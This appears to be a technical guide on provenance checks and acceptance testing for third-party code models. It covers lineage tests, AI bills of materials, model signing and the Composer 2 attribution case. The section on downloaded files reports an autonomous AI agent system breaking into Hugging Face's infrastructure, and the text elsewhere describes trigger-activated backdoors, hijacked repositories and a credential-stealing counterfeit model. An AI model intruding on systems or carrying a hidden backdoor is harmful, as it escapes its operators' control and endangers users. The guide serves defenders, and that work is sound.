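# Acceptance Testing and Provenance Assurance for Third-Party Code Models

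## What a team takes on when it adopts a code model

A code model is a language model that people use to write, change or review software, alone or inside a coding tool. Most software teams use a model that another organization trained, much as they use open-source packages, and are then responsible for the software it helps produce. Two kinds of checks can inform the decision to adopt a model. Provenance assurance establishes who made the model, what they made it from, and how. Acceptance testing measures the model's behavior, before it enters use, against a pass mark the team has already set. Both borrow from security practices developed for packages, some of which are poorly suited to models.

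### Where the model sits in the pipeline

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

In autocomplete, an editor sends the text around the cursor to the model and displays a continuation, which the developer accepts or rejects. In a coding agent, a program gives the model a task, runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the results and repeats this until the work is finished. A bad command can therefore take effect before anyone reads it. Teams also use models as reviewers, which read a proposed change and return comments or a verdict. A reviewer's errors are hard to notice because it makes no comment about a vulnerability it misses.

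### The forms in which it arrives

The simplest way to adopt a code model is to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The download is a set of files containing the weights, a configuration, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports more than two million models on Hugging Face, a public registry.

Many users run a quantized copy instead. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision so the model can run on cheaper hardware. At 16 bits each, 30 billion weights take about 60 gigabytes; at 4 bits, they take somewhat over 15. In GGUF, a common file format for such copies, the usual methods group the weights into blocks and store a shared scale for each block plus a small integer code for each weight. The software then approximates each weight by multiplying its code by the block's scale. Liu and Tsai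 (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the person who makes the copy usually does not work for the model's developer.

A further-trained derivative is a base model that someone has trained further, for instance on code in one programming language. Someone else may train the derivative again, and a third party may quantize the result. This chain is the model's lineage. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* reviews earlier research that found these dependencies were often implicit and poorly tracked.

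A team that uses a hosted model sends text over a network and never sees the model's files. The provider chooses both the weights and the serving stack, meaning the hardware, software and settings on which the model runs. A coding product adds another layer because its vendor picks the model, adds its own instructions and may later switch to another model. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper from a British innovation company and an Oxford research center, warns that such services hide the layers beneath them. In its workshop, 78% of participants said their organization had limited or partial visibility into its AI supply chain. The workshop's survey had 18 respondents, so the figure shows that the complaint exists but not how widespread it is.

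### The supply-chain argument

In the conference paper *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue that all this should be treated as a matter of software security. In their comparison, training data corresponds roughly to a package's dependencies, training code to its source code, the training run to the build, and the finished model to the package that users install. Attackers can target any of these points, and some have already uploaded malware to model registries or published models under names that resemble a well-known organization's.

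Their remedy is for publishers to sign their models and commit, in a form that others can check, to the data they trained on. To the objection that the tooling is still too unstable for such measures, they reply that the registries could adopt signing without changes to the training frameworks. To the objection that any workable measure would add too much overhead, they reply that signing adds little beyond computing the hashes. They concede that a signature gives the user no information about what the model does, a limit that matters a great deal for code models.

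### How teams secure an ordinary package

The existing practices are meant to guard against attacks like the one on the Python library litellm. In March 2026, attackers used a leaked publishing credential to upload versions of the library that stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the registry that distributes most Python packages, the bad versions stayed up for two hours and 32 minutes, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times.

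Pinning means naming one exact version of a package instead of accepting the latest. A lockfile does this for all direct and indirect dependencies by recording their versions in an automatically generated file (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025, *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers*). PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of litellm installs were unpinned and fetched the newest version. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports Daniel Hnyk's count of 2,337 packages that depended on litellm, 88% of which had no pin that would have kept the bad version out.

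A hash is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. When a team lists the expected hash beside the version, the installer rejects any file whose hash does not match. This guards against a compromised registry, as pip's *Repeatable Installs* explains, and against a package that changes without a new version number.

A signature cryptographically proves that the holder of a given identity vouched for given hashes, and an attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about a particular file. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns against relying too heavily on either, because a valid signature shows where a package came from but not whether that source deserves trust. A change of signer is still useful evidence. Python's newer lockfile format records each file's publisher, and snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* advises reviewers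 to treat the sudden disappearance of a publisher entry as a likely sign of trouble.

Build provenance records how a package was built from source code. The Build track of the SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades it by level. Level 0 requires nothing. Level 1 requires a provenance record, though anyone could forge it. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 hardens that service so that one build cannot influence another or reach the signing keys, which protects against tampering during the build.

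A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency issued with partners in more than a dozen countries, describes a nested inventory in which each component has its own inventory. This edition adds a hash for each component and applies to AI software too, although an AI bill of materials may need further entries. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), distinguishes a bill of materials, which covers what is in a package, from signed provenance, which also covers how the package was made.

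Under Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the package bit for bit. If litellm's build is reproducible, an outsider can rebuild the package and compare hashes instead of trusting the publisher.

A vulnerability advisory is a public notice with an identifier (PYSEC-2026-2 for the litellm notice), a description and the affected versions. A scanner matches these notices against a lockfile or bill of materials, which matters most when the affected package is deep in the dependency tree. Chaudhuri and colleagues recall that Log4j, the Java library behind the serious Log4Shell vulnerability, was as many as twelve layers down in some software.

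Finally, before moving to a new litellm release, a careful team reruns regression tests, which are tests whose correct results it already knows. For a package, the results are usually clear. A function has broken if it returned the right value under the old version and raises an error under the new one.

### What these practices assume

All of this depends on three properties of ordinary code: people can read it, the same input gives the same output, and a flaw is in a particular place that a patch can change. These properties have exceptions even in packages, but all three hold less well for models.

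When a supplier withholds source code, an analyst can still take the compiled program apart, but Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that model weights offer no such fallback. Semgrep, which sells code-security tools, overstates how transparent ordinary programs are. Chaudhuri and colleagues observe that nobody can determine in general whether a program ever executes a given vulnerable piece of its code. Even so, programs are easier to inspect than weights. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, explains that a model's knowledge is spread across its weights rather than stored in specific locations. A reviewer who opens a weights file finds tables of numbers, with no single line that makes the model leave out an input check.

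The second property does not hold for the model's output, because the serving software normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Two identical requests can therefore produce different programs. A team can still check whether the model has changed by hashing its files, but not by hashing what it writes.

Rebuilding a model's files is also difficult. Outsiders can seldom repeat the training, which would take the original data and a great deal of computing. Quantization is a much smaller step, but Liu and Tsai found that of the 198 repositories they could assess among the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, none recorded enough about the build environment for a third party to rebuild the file. The comparable share for packages in Debian, a Linux distribution, is over 96%. Poor disclosure is part of the cause. For four repositories that published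 their other inputs, the researchers supplied two missing settings and rebuilt seven of eight files exactly on standard x86 processors.

A flaw in a model's behavior is harder to locate and patch than a bad package release. The registry could deal with the litellm attack by removing two bad releases, but a model that leaves a database open to attack in one task out of twenty has no comparable part to remove. Its developer can train it further, but that changes many weights at once and may disturb behavior that was previously sound. Advisories reflect this difficulty. The standard catalog, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), covers weaknesses in a product that violate confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA, which publishes models itself and so has a stake in the question, holds that an individual model is usually the wrong scope for a CVE entry and that the real vulnerabilities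 are in the frameworks and applications around it. OpenAI (2025) likewise assigns CVE numbers to technical flaws that could compromise its systems, software or data. A team that relies on advisories can therefore expect to learn of a bug in the program that loads its model, but may never be told that the model writes insecure code.

The older practices are still needed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance with agencies from seven other countries, states that the considerations for any new software still apply to AI components, and adds tests of the model's behavior at the start and periodically afterwards. These tests fill a gap, because the white paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues explicitly leaves the quality of a model's behavior out of its scope.

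### Behavior as a rate

If every output is a random draw, one good result is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. Testers can set the software to always choose the most likely token. This removes most of the variation, though tiny differences in arithmetic can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. Developers may also not use that setting in practice. Testers can estimate how often a result occurs, and four statistical terms recur in that work.

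- The failure rate is the share of runs, on a stated set of tasks, in which the output fails a stated check; if *k* of *n* runs fail, the estimate is *k*/*n*.
- A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, computed by a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%.
- Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size.
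- A false alarm is a test result that signals a change when none has occurred.

The number of runs matters more than newcomers tend to expect. Ten failures in 100 runs give a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of roughly 5.5% to 17.4%, while 100 failures in 1,000 runs narrow it to 8.3% to 12.0%. Suppose an update raises the true failure rate from 10% to 15%. At the usual 5% threshold for false alarms, comparing 100 runs before the update with 100 after it detects the change about one time in five. Comparing 1,000 runs on each side detects it more than nine times in ten. Running more checks also makes a false alarm more likely. A team that runs 20 independent checks at that threshold on an unchanged model will see at least one false alarm about 64% of the time.

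These figures are valid only if the runs are independent samples of the work the model will do. A thousand runs of one task measure the model only on that task, and a rate measured on short exercises may not apply to a large codebase.

### Ways adoption can go wrong

- A malicious file runs an attacker's code on the team's machines when they load the model.
- Someone swaps the weights, in storage or behind a hosted service, and the team runs a model it did not choose.
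- The publisher does not declare the true base model, so the team inherits license terms and defects that it knows nothing about.
- The model writes poor code, with bugs or vulnerabilities that nobody intended.
- The quality of the code depends on the customer, so that some users get weaker work than others for the same request.
- The model contains a backdoor, harmful behavior that someone planted deliberately and that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase in the input.
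- The model or its serving stack changes silently under the same name, and earlier test results stop describing what the team runs.

Of these entries, malicious files are an established problem, while the evidence for backdoors is thinner. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe cases of malicious files from 2023 and early 2024, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre cites research from 2025 that found such files still passing the checks on popular sharing platforms. As of July 2026, Semgrep knew of no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. That is only mildly reassuring because detection methods are poor. Measuring a model's ordinary failure rate does not help much either, because a backdoored model can score perfectly on every input that lacks the trigger.

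### An invented example

In this hypothetical case, a firm with 200 developers wants a coding agent that keeps its source code in-house. It picks an open-weight code model and downloads a 4-bit quantized copy that a third party made and uploaded to a public registry. The firm plans to run the copy on its own servers, where the agent will read private repositories, execute commands and propose changes. The model must first pass the firm's admission gate, which checks any new component before it enters the development pipeline.

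When the firm runs the model itself, no outside provider can suddenly replace the weights. But the firm has to establish which model the third party modified and how, and it becomes responsible for a serving stack whose updates may alter the model's behavior. The volume of work also makes rare flaws matter. If each developer gives the agent ten tasks a day, the firm receives 2,000 pieces of work daily. A serious flaw in 0.5% of them would mean ten flawed changes a day. If the firm tries 300 representative tasks before adoption and finds no such flaw, it can rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%, or 20 flawed changes a day.

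## Finding out which model it is and what it was built from

The firm in the example has downloaded a file whose name specifies a code model, a size and a 4-bit format. The uploader chose that name, so the firm still has to find out what the file contains. It can ask the supplier which model it is and what it was built from, then read the license, any technical report and the model card (the developer's own description of the model). Then it can test the claim on the weights or the outputs. Asking comes first because most lineage tests compare a model with a named candidate, so a team with no idea of the base model has to try every plausible one.

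### The Composer 2 case

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in coding agent, and its maker, Anysphere, trains some of the models it offers. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) gave prices and benchmark scores for a new model and called it "frontier-level". As eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* points out, the launch post of March 19 did not name the model that Cursor had started from. The post did credit the improvement to the company's "first continued pretraining run", which was a clue. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, and continuing it requires an already pretrained model.

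Within hours, a developer who posts as Fynn identified the model Composer 2 was built from. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed Cursor's network traffic through a proxy, a program that can record the messages passing between an application and a server. One outgoing request contained the model identifier `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. The readable parts point to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and to reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding good results. Cursor had blocked this sort of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well, so later customers could not repeat the check. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees with the discovery.

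The identifier was good evidence that the model was built on Kimi. Cursor's engineers could have typed anything there, but they probably did not expect customers to read it and had no reason to mislead themselves. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, soon acknowledged the Kimi base, and co-founder Aman Sanger called its omission from the launch post "a miss".

Robinson's post, which Dataconomy reproduces, put the base's share at about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model. The Decoder repeated this as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different quantity. Cursor started from the whole of Kimi K2.5 and then adjusted it, so the figure does not mean that only a quarter of Composer 2 comes from Moonshot. A share of compute measures how much work each company did, and gives little indication of how much of the base's behavior, including its flaws, survived. Robinson said Composer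 2's test results were so different from Kimi's because of the extra training. A buyer therefore could not have recognized the base from published scores.

A buyer could have asked Cursor five questions before signing, and most of the answers are now public.

- *Which model did you start from?* The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for any one token.
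- *Why that model, and how did you test it?* Cursor compared it with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. Kimi scored highest on coding knowledge, at 83.2% against 68.9% for DeepSeek and 79.2% for GLM-5. DeepSeek did better at keeping track of successive file edits and at predicting Cursor's own code. Kimi's efficiency on Cursor's infrastructure also counted in its favor. None of the criteria in the report's account of the choice concerns security.
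- *What training did you add, and on what data?* Cursor continued the pretraining on a mix consisting mostly of code, trained briefly on specific coding tasks, and then ran RL in simulated Cursor sessions. Composer 2.5, the successor, has the same base, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists its additional training data as undisclosed.
- *Who hosts the base, and on what terms?* Moonshot's statement, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes an authorized commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company. VentureBeat still questioned whether Cursor had at first met the attribution terms of Kimi's license.
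- *Will you tell us if the base or the owner changes?* Sanger promised to name the base at the next launch. The owner did change: Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had acquired it.

Customers had few ways to check for themselves what Composer 2 was built from. VentureBeat's *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here* found no indication in the launch materials that the model was available outside Cursor, so customers had no weights to compare. They could examine only the model's outputs and network traffic, and a contract may forbid them to intercept the traffic. For a hosted product, a written statement of the model's origin in the contract is easier to obtain than technical proof, and it gives the customer a remedy if it is false.

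### Why companies lose track of the models they use

Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash were the three case studies in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which the chairmen of two US House committees released on November 20. The report describes an inquiry into where Chinese open-weight models come from, how their developers train them, and how American companies acquire them. Both chairmen are Republicans, and they use it to argue for a national effort to build American alternatives. The report is most useful here for what the companies told investigators about their own records.

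Their first finding is that use of these models is widespread but hard to track. A company can download open weights without any contract with the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) explains that spending figures can therefore be a poor guide to how widely companies use the models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the report's figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year. Download counts are also a weak measure of use, because some downloads go unused and a single copy may serve millions of customers. The report's foreword, from the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner, adds that someone can adapt a model, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its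 origin, a description that closely fits Composer 2.

DoorDash was able to produce an inventory. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. It counted only families that had cost at least $5,000 each in computing and serving. That threshold is better suited to tracking spending than security risk, because a small code model on one developer's laptop could write a great deal of production code without reaching it.

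DoorDash also estimated that replacing one of these models, which was embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months. The company said it could move most of its other uses to another model almost immediately. An inventory should therefore record where each model is embedded, since a list of names doesn't show how long a replacement would take.

A coding tool may also use several models at once. According to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test*, a DoorDash co-founder wrote in July 2026 that the company's AI code reviewer sent simpler work to Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5. If someone finds a vulnerability that the reviewer missed, the inventory alone will not show which model reviewed the code, so the tool has to log which model handled each change.

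The chairmen's 12 recommendations include a standard for establishing where models come from and an AI bill of materials, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The bill of materials would help buyers identify the models behind a product and trace their origins. Both are proposals and are not binding until Congress or an agency acts on them.

### What an AI bill of materials should contain

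A detailed template for such a document already exists. On May 12, 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of seven large democracies, published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. The elements are voluntary, fall into seven clusters, and supplement the entries in an ordinary software bill of materials.

| Cluster | What it records | Example for a code model |
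|---|---|---|
| Metadata | The bill of materials itself: its author, version, date and signature | Whether the model's developer or the buyer compiled it |
| System level properties | The whole AI system, its components and its data flows | Whether the coding agent sends source code to outside services |
| Models | Each model's identity, origin, properties and license | The base model and the hash of the weights |
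| Datasets properties | The data used over the model's life, with its origin and license | The code repositories in the training data |
| Infrastructure | The software and hardware needed to run the system | The version of the serving software |
| Security properties | Security controls, certifications and links to known vulnerabilities | Filters on the commands an agent may run |
| Key performance indicators | Security measurements and operational figures | Resistance to manipulation, response time |

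The models cluster has 13 fields, several of which identify the model. The *name* is for human readers, while the *identifier* should let software look up the model in databases. The identifier can be a package address or the hash of a particular commit (a saved state of a repository). The *version* distinguishes releases. The *producer* field accepts several entries, so it can list the companies that did the pretraining and the later training separately. If Cursor had supplied such a record for Composer 2, Moonshot would have belonged in the producer field.

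The *hash value* covers the weights or other model files, and a companion field names the algorithm used to compute it. The agencies say to enter "unknown" if the record's author has no access to the files, as a customer compiling a record for a hosted model will have to do.

Lineage has no field of its own. It belongs in the *description*, along with the model's capabilities and limitations, and should include any model that the producer trained further or used for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The description is usually free text, which software cannot search reliably. The *dependency relationship* in the metadata cluster is a better place because it can record one component as the descendant of another. A buyer should ask for lineage there too, with an identifier for each ancestor. Quantization has no separate field either, although it is often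 the most recent step in a downloaded model's lineage.

The models cluster has entries for the training techniques the producer used. The datasets cluster covers each dataset's name, content, hash, license and provenance, including who collected the data and how they processed it. It also covers whether the data includes personal or copyrighted material. A buyer would learn a lot from complete entries, but a supplier can technically comply by linking to a vague model card.

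The agencies did not specify a file format, but two formats already common for ordinary bills of materials can hold most of this information. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models, with an embedded model card and a "pedigree" section that lists the model's ancestors. Since version 3.0, SPDX has had separate profiles for AI models and datasets, and it can link a model to its training data. With either format, a scanner can search thousands of records for one base model if the records all use the same identifier for it.

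### A record for the example

Below is a short record for the firm's quantized model. All the names are invented. The firm compiled the record itself because the person who uploaded the file supplied none.

| Field | Entry | Can the firm verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Heron Coder 30B, version 1.1, 4-bit GGUF | Yes, by comparing the weights with the developer's release |
| Identifier | Registry address and commit hash | Yes, by downloading that commit again |
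| Producers | Northlake Labs (training); registry user "millrace" (quantization) | In part; a signature would tie files to an identity |
| Hash | SHA-256 value of the downloaded file | Yes, by computing it |
| Lineage, last step | Heron Coder 30B, converted to 4 bits | Yes, by repeating the conversion or comparing weights |
| Lineage, earlier step | Heron Base 30B, trained further on code | Probably, by a statistical test, if the base is public |
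| Training methods | Continued pretraining, then RL | No |
| Training data | "Permissively licensed code"; hash unknown | No |
| License | Apache 2.0 for the copy and the original | The text, yes; its validity depends on the true lineage |
| Serving software | Name and version of the firm's own installation | Yes |

The firm can verify only the entries about files it has. For the training data, it has only Northlake's word. Even a published hash would only let the firm confirm that it had the same dataset as Northlake, not that Northlake had trained on that dataset and nothing else. The license is also easy to overlook. "Millrace" can attach any license text to the upload, but if the original has stricter terms, the firm is still bound by them.

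A signature on the bill of materials does not prove these claims. The agencies warn that a bill of materials does not provide enough protection on its own and recommend connecting it to vulnerability scanners and advisories.

### Testing lineage from the weights

The firm's best test is to repeat the last step by downloading Northlake's original weights, running the same conversion and comparing hashes. Uploaders seldom record every setting, as Liu and Tsai found, so a mismatch may simply mean that the firm used a different version of the converter.

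In that case the firm can compare the weights directly. Suppose a block of the file has a scale of 0.01 and the original weight is 0.0537. The nearest available value is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, an error of 0.0037. In the simplest conversion method, the rounding error is never more than half the scale, here 0.005. If nearly all of the 30 billion weights fall within that margin, the file certainly came from Heron Coder or a very close relative. But someone could still have altered the model before converting it, because a little further training often moves individual weights by less than the rounding error. A matching hash would rule this out, so the firm has good reason to try the exact rebuild first, or to make its own quantized copy and discard the stranger's.

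The earlier step, from Heron Base to Heron Coder, involved training, so the weights will differ by more than rounding. They will still be related, because further training usually leaves most weights close to where they began. The corresponding weights of two separately trained models are almost uncorrelated, because developers start pretraining from random numbers.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this observation into a formal test. The internal units in a layer of a neural network have no natural order, so shuffling them and adjusting the neighboring connections to match leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. The test makes many shuffled copies of one model and measures how similar the original and each copy are to the other model. If the two models began from independent random numbers, the original should be no more similar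 than a shuffled copy, and the chance of it being more similar than all of 99 copies is 1 in 100. The researchers ran their tests on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, including pairs in which one model had been trained much further.

Someone can defeat this version of the test and hide a model's ancestry by shuffling the model's units before publishing it. The researchers therefore built another test that first matches up units that respond alike in the two models. This test still works after shuffling, and even when the architecture has changed, and it can identify which parts of a model came from elsewhere. For example, it traced how Meta had cut down its Llama 3.1 8B model to create the starting point for Llama 3.2 3B. Its mathematical guarantee is weaker, because the researchers observed the false-alarm rate in experiments rather than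 deriving it.

Neither version can detect distillation. A model trained from random initial weights on another model's outputs will pass as independent, because its weights have a separate origin. The House report cites an assessment by US agencies that six leading Chinese developers ran industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models. A buyer who wants to know whether a model was distilled depends mostly on the supplier's answer.

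### Testing lineage from tokenizers and outputs

The tokenizer is the easiest component to compare. Its vocabulary often has more than 100,000 entries, and two teams working separately would almost never produce the same list in the same order, so an exact match is strong evidence that the tokenizers have a common source. It is weaker evidence that the weights do, because anyone can train a model from scratch with a published tokenizer. A supplier can also replace the tokenizer and retrain the parts of the model that depend on it, so a mismatch does not prove that two models are unrelated.

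A customer of a hosted model can sometimes apply this test from outside. Many services charge by the token and report how many each request used. The customer can send unusual strings, such as rare words, long runs of spaces or code in several languages, and compare the counts with those from each candidate's tokenizer. The service's hidden instructions also add tokens, but the number is usually constant, so the customer can subtract it. Average token sizes are much less informative than counts for individual strings. For example, according to a footnote to Cursor's launch post, Composer's tokens are about the same size as those in OpenAI's GPT models, and Anthropic's are around 15% smaller. Many tokenizers would fit that description.

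Output tests need no access to files. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test based on the observation that a derived model tends to continue a text in the same way as its base. The test gives the same prompts to the suspect model, the candidate base and a set of unrelated control models, then counts how often the suspect agrees with each of the others on the next token. The controls are essential because all competent models agree on many easy continuations. As an invented example, suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 480. With that many prompts, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 percentage points, so a gap of 14 points is strong evidence that the suspect and the candidate are related.

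The researchers tested the method on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. Its precision was 90 to 95%, so 5 to 10% of the derivations it reported were false. Its recall was 80 to 90%, so it missed 10 to 20% of the true ones. These results justify pressing a supplier for an explanation, but one positive result is not enough to accuse anyone of concealment. A buyer who tests one suspect model against many candidates also has to allow for more false positives, and poorly chosen controls can make models that are merely similar look as if one was derived from the other. If the true base is not among the candidates, the test may identify a related model instead.

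Composer 2 would have been hard to test this way. Kimi K2.5 is about 250 times larger than the biggest models in that study, Cursor's own training accounted for three quarters of the compute, and the product adds its own instructions and tools to every request. Each of these could weaken the agreement between the two models or make it harder to measure. A supplier who wants to hide the base model can make testing harder still by training the model further or altering its outputs. The network request that Fynn intercepted revealed the base model faster than any statistical test could have.

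Developers can make a model easier to identify later by planting a fingerprint, a secret prompt that should make the model and any models built from it give an unusual fixed reply. Fingerprints mainly help developers enforce their licenses, because buyers normally do not know the prompt. Extensive further training can erase a fingerprint, and a hosted service can filter out the reply.

### Whether country of origin is a useful guide to risk

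Once a buyer has established a model's lineage, they could accept or reject the model based on its developer's country. The House chairmen come close to recommending this. They argue that a model reflects the priorities and choices of the people who trained it, and that Chinese developers increasingly answer to their government. They also warn of dependence, because some newer Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Their report cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics, which is a reason to test the specific model being considered. Origin is also easier to check than behavior, and some customers, especially governments, forbid certain origins regardless of test results.

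The first objection is that it is hard to assign a model to a country. Composer 2, for example, was an American company's product built on a Chinese base model. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports research in which Cisco concluded that country-of-origin labels can obscure a model's upstream dependencies and the behavior it inherits from them. The chairmen's own claims about distillation add to the difficulty, because they imply that some Chinese models learned part of their behavior from American ones.

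A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to several of the risks a software team faces. The committees acknowledge that running a Chinese model on servers in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. An uploader in any country can post a malicious file, and the firm's own quantized copy came through an anonymous registry user whose country is unknown. A model from a trusted country can still generate code that lacks an input check.

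Country of origin is therefore most useful for the legal question of whether a customer's contract permits the model and the commercial question of whether future versions will remain available on the same terms. It can also justify testing for particular behaviors, but it is a poor guide to how often the model writes insecure code. A label that names only the last company in the chain is unreliable even for legal questions. The firm also needs the countries of Northlake Labs and of whoever trained Heron Base, and it should record "unknown" for "millrace".

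## Checking the downloaded files

The firm's record for Heron Coder describes the file it meant to download. The firm still has to check that nobody has swapped or altered the file and that opening it is safe. Until then, the download belongs on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or keys. The work goes in this order:

1. Pin the repository to one exact revision and download only that revision.
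2. Compute the files' hashes, compare them with the published ones, and verify the signature if there is one.
3. Scan everything in the repository, including scripts, templates and configuration files.
4. Load the weights from a format that cannot run code, still in isolation.
5. Store the approved files internally and let production servers load only that copy.

### Hijacked and counterfeit repositories

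Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's name followed by the model's name, and a program that asks for a model this way normally gets the newest version. In September 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how an attacker can exploit this. When an author deletes their account, anyone can register the author's name again and upload a different model under the original model's name. The takeover is harder to notice if the author first transferred the model to a new owner, for example after an acquisition. Hugging Face redirects requests for the model from its old address to its new one, so users have no reason to update their code. If an attacker then registers the old author's name and uploads a model at the old address, the same requests fetch the attacker's model.

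Unit 42 found models with abandoned author names in the catalogs of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. For each service, the researchers registered one of these names and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to them, which gave them access to the environment running it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names an attacker could claim. Google now scans daily for models with abandoned author names, but anyone who fetches models by name alone is still at risk.

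Pinning to a commit closes this gap. Git, the version-control system behind these repositories, computes a commit's identifier from its contents, so an attacker who takes over the name cannot serve different files under the old identifier, and the download fails instead. The team should pin the full identifier, because a branch or tag name can later point to other files.

Pinning does not help a team that picks the wrong repository. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a counterfeit of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model that copied the original's model card almost word for word. Its instructions told users to run a script. The script printed fake training output, and a function whose name suggested that it verified checksums fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it out of sight. On Windows machines, this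 installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, which sells AI security, says the numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns. A team should therefore ignore a repository's popularity and follow a link to it from the developer's own site. HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories from another account, five of which had "GGUF" in their names. Although a GGUF file cannot run code by itself, a script in the same repository can.

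Attackers can also target the registry. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure in July. The company found no evidence that the intruder had altered any public models. But someone who controls a registry could replace both a file and its published hash, and a user's hash check would still pass. A developer's signature guards against this because the registry does not hold the signing key.

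### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a standard format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the standard works with any model format and leaves the model's files unchanged. Northlake Labs, for example, could sign the original Heron Coder using Sigstore, a public signing service.

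1. Northlake's signing tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the configuration and the tokenizer, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. A Northlake employee or an automated training job logs in with an existing account. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model, so there is no long-lived key for an attacker to steal.
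3. The tool signs the whole manifest and saves the manifest, signature and certificate in one separate file.
4. Sigstore enters the event in a public log. Northlake can watch the log for signatures it did not authorize, and users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.
5. The firm downloads the model and the signature file and specifies the identity it expects. Its own tool checks the certificate, the log entry and the signature, then recomputes every hash and compares it with the manifest.

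Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why one signature covers the whole manifest. If Northlake signed each file separately, someone could combine properly signed files from different versions into a model that Northlake never released. Red Hat also demonstrates the check on one of IBM's Granite models, where deleting the small file `config.json` makes verification fail even though the weights are intact.

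A developer can also sign with an ordinary company certificate or a plain key. These options suit organizations that already manage keys, but they don't include the public log.

### Who signs, and what a signature proves

NVIDIA reports in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog, and that it was the first major model hub to do so. Its example of a signed model is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Users verify it with NVIDIA's certificate, so the signature shows that NVIDIA released these files, not that Meta did.

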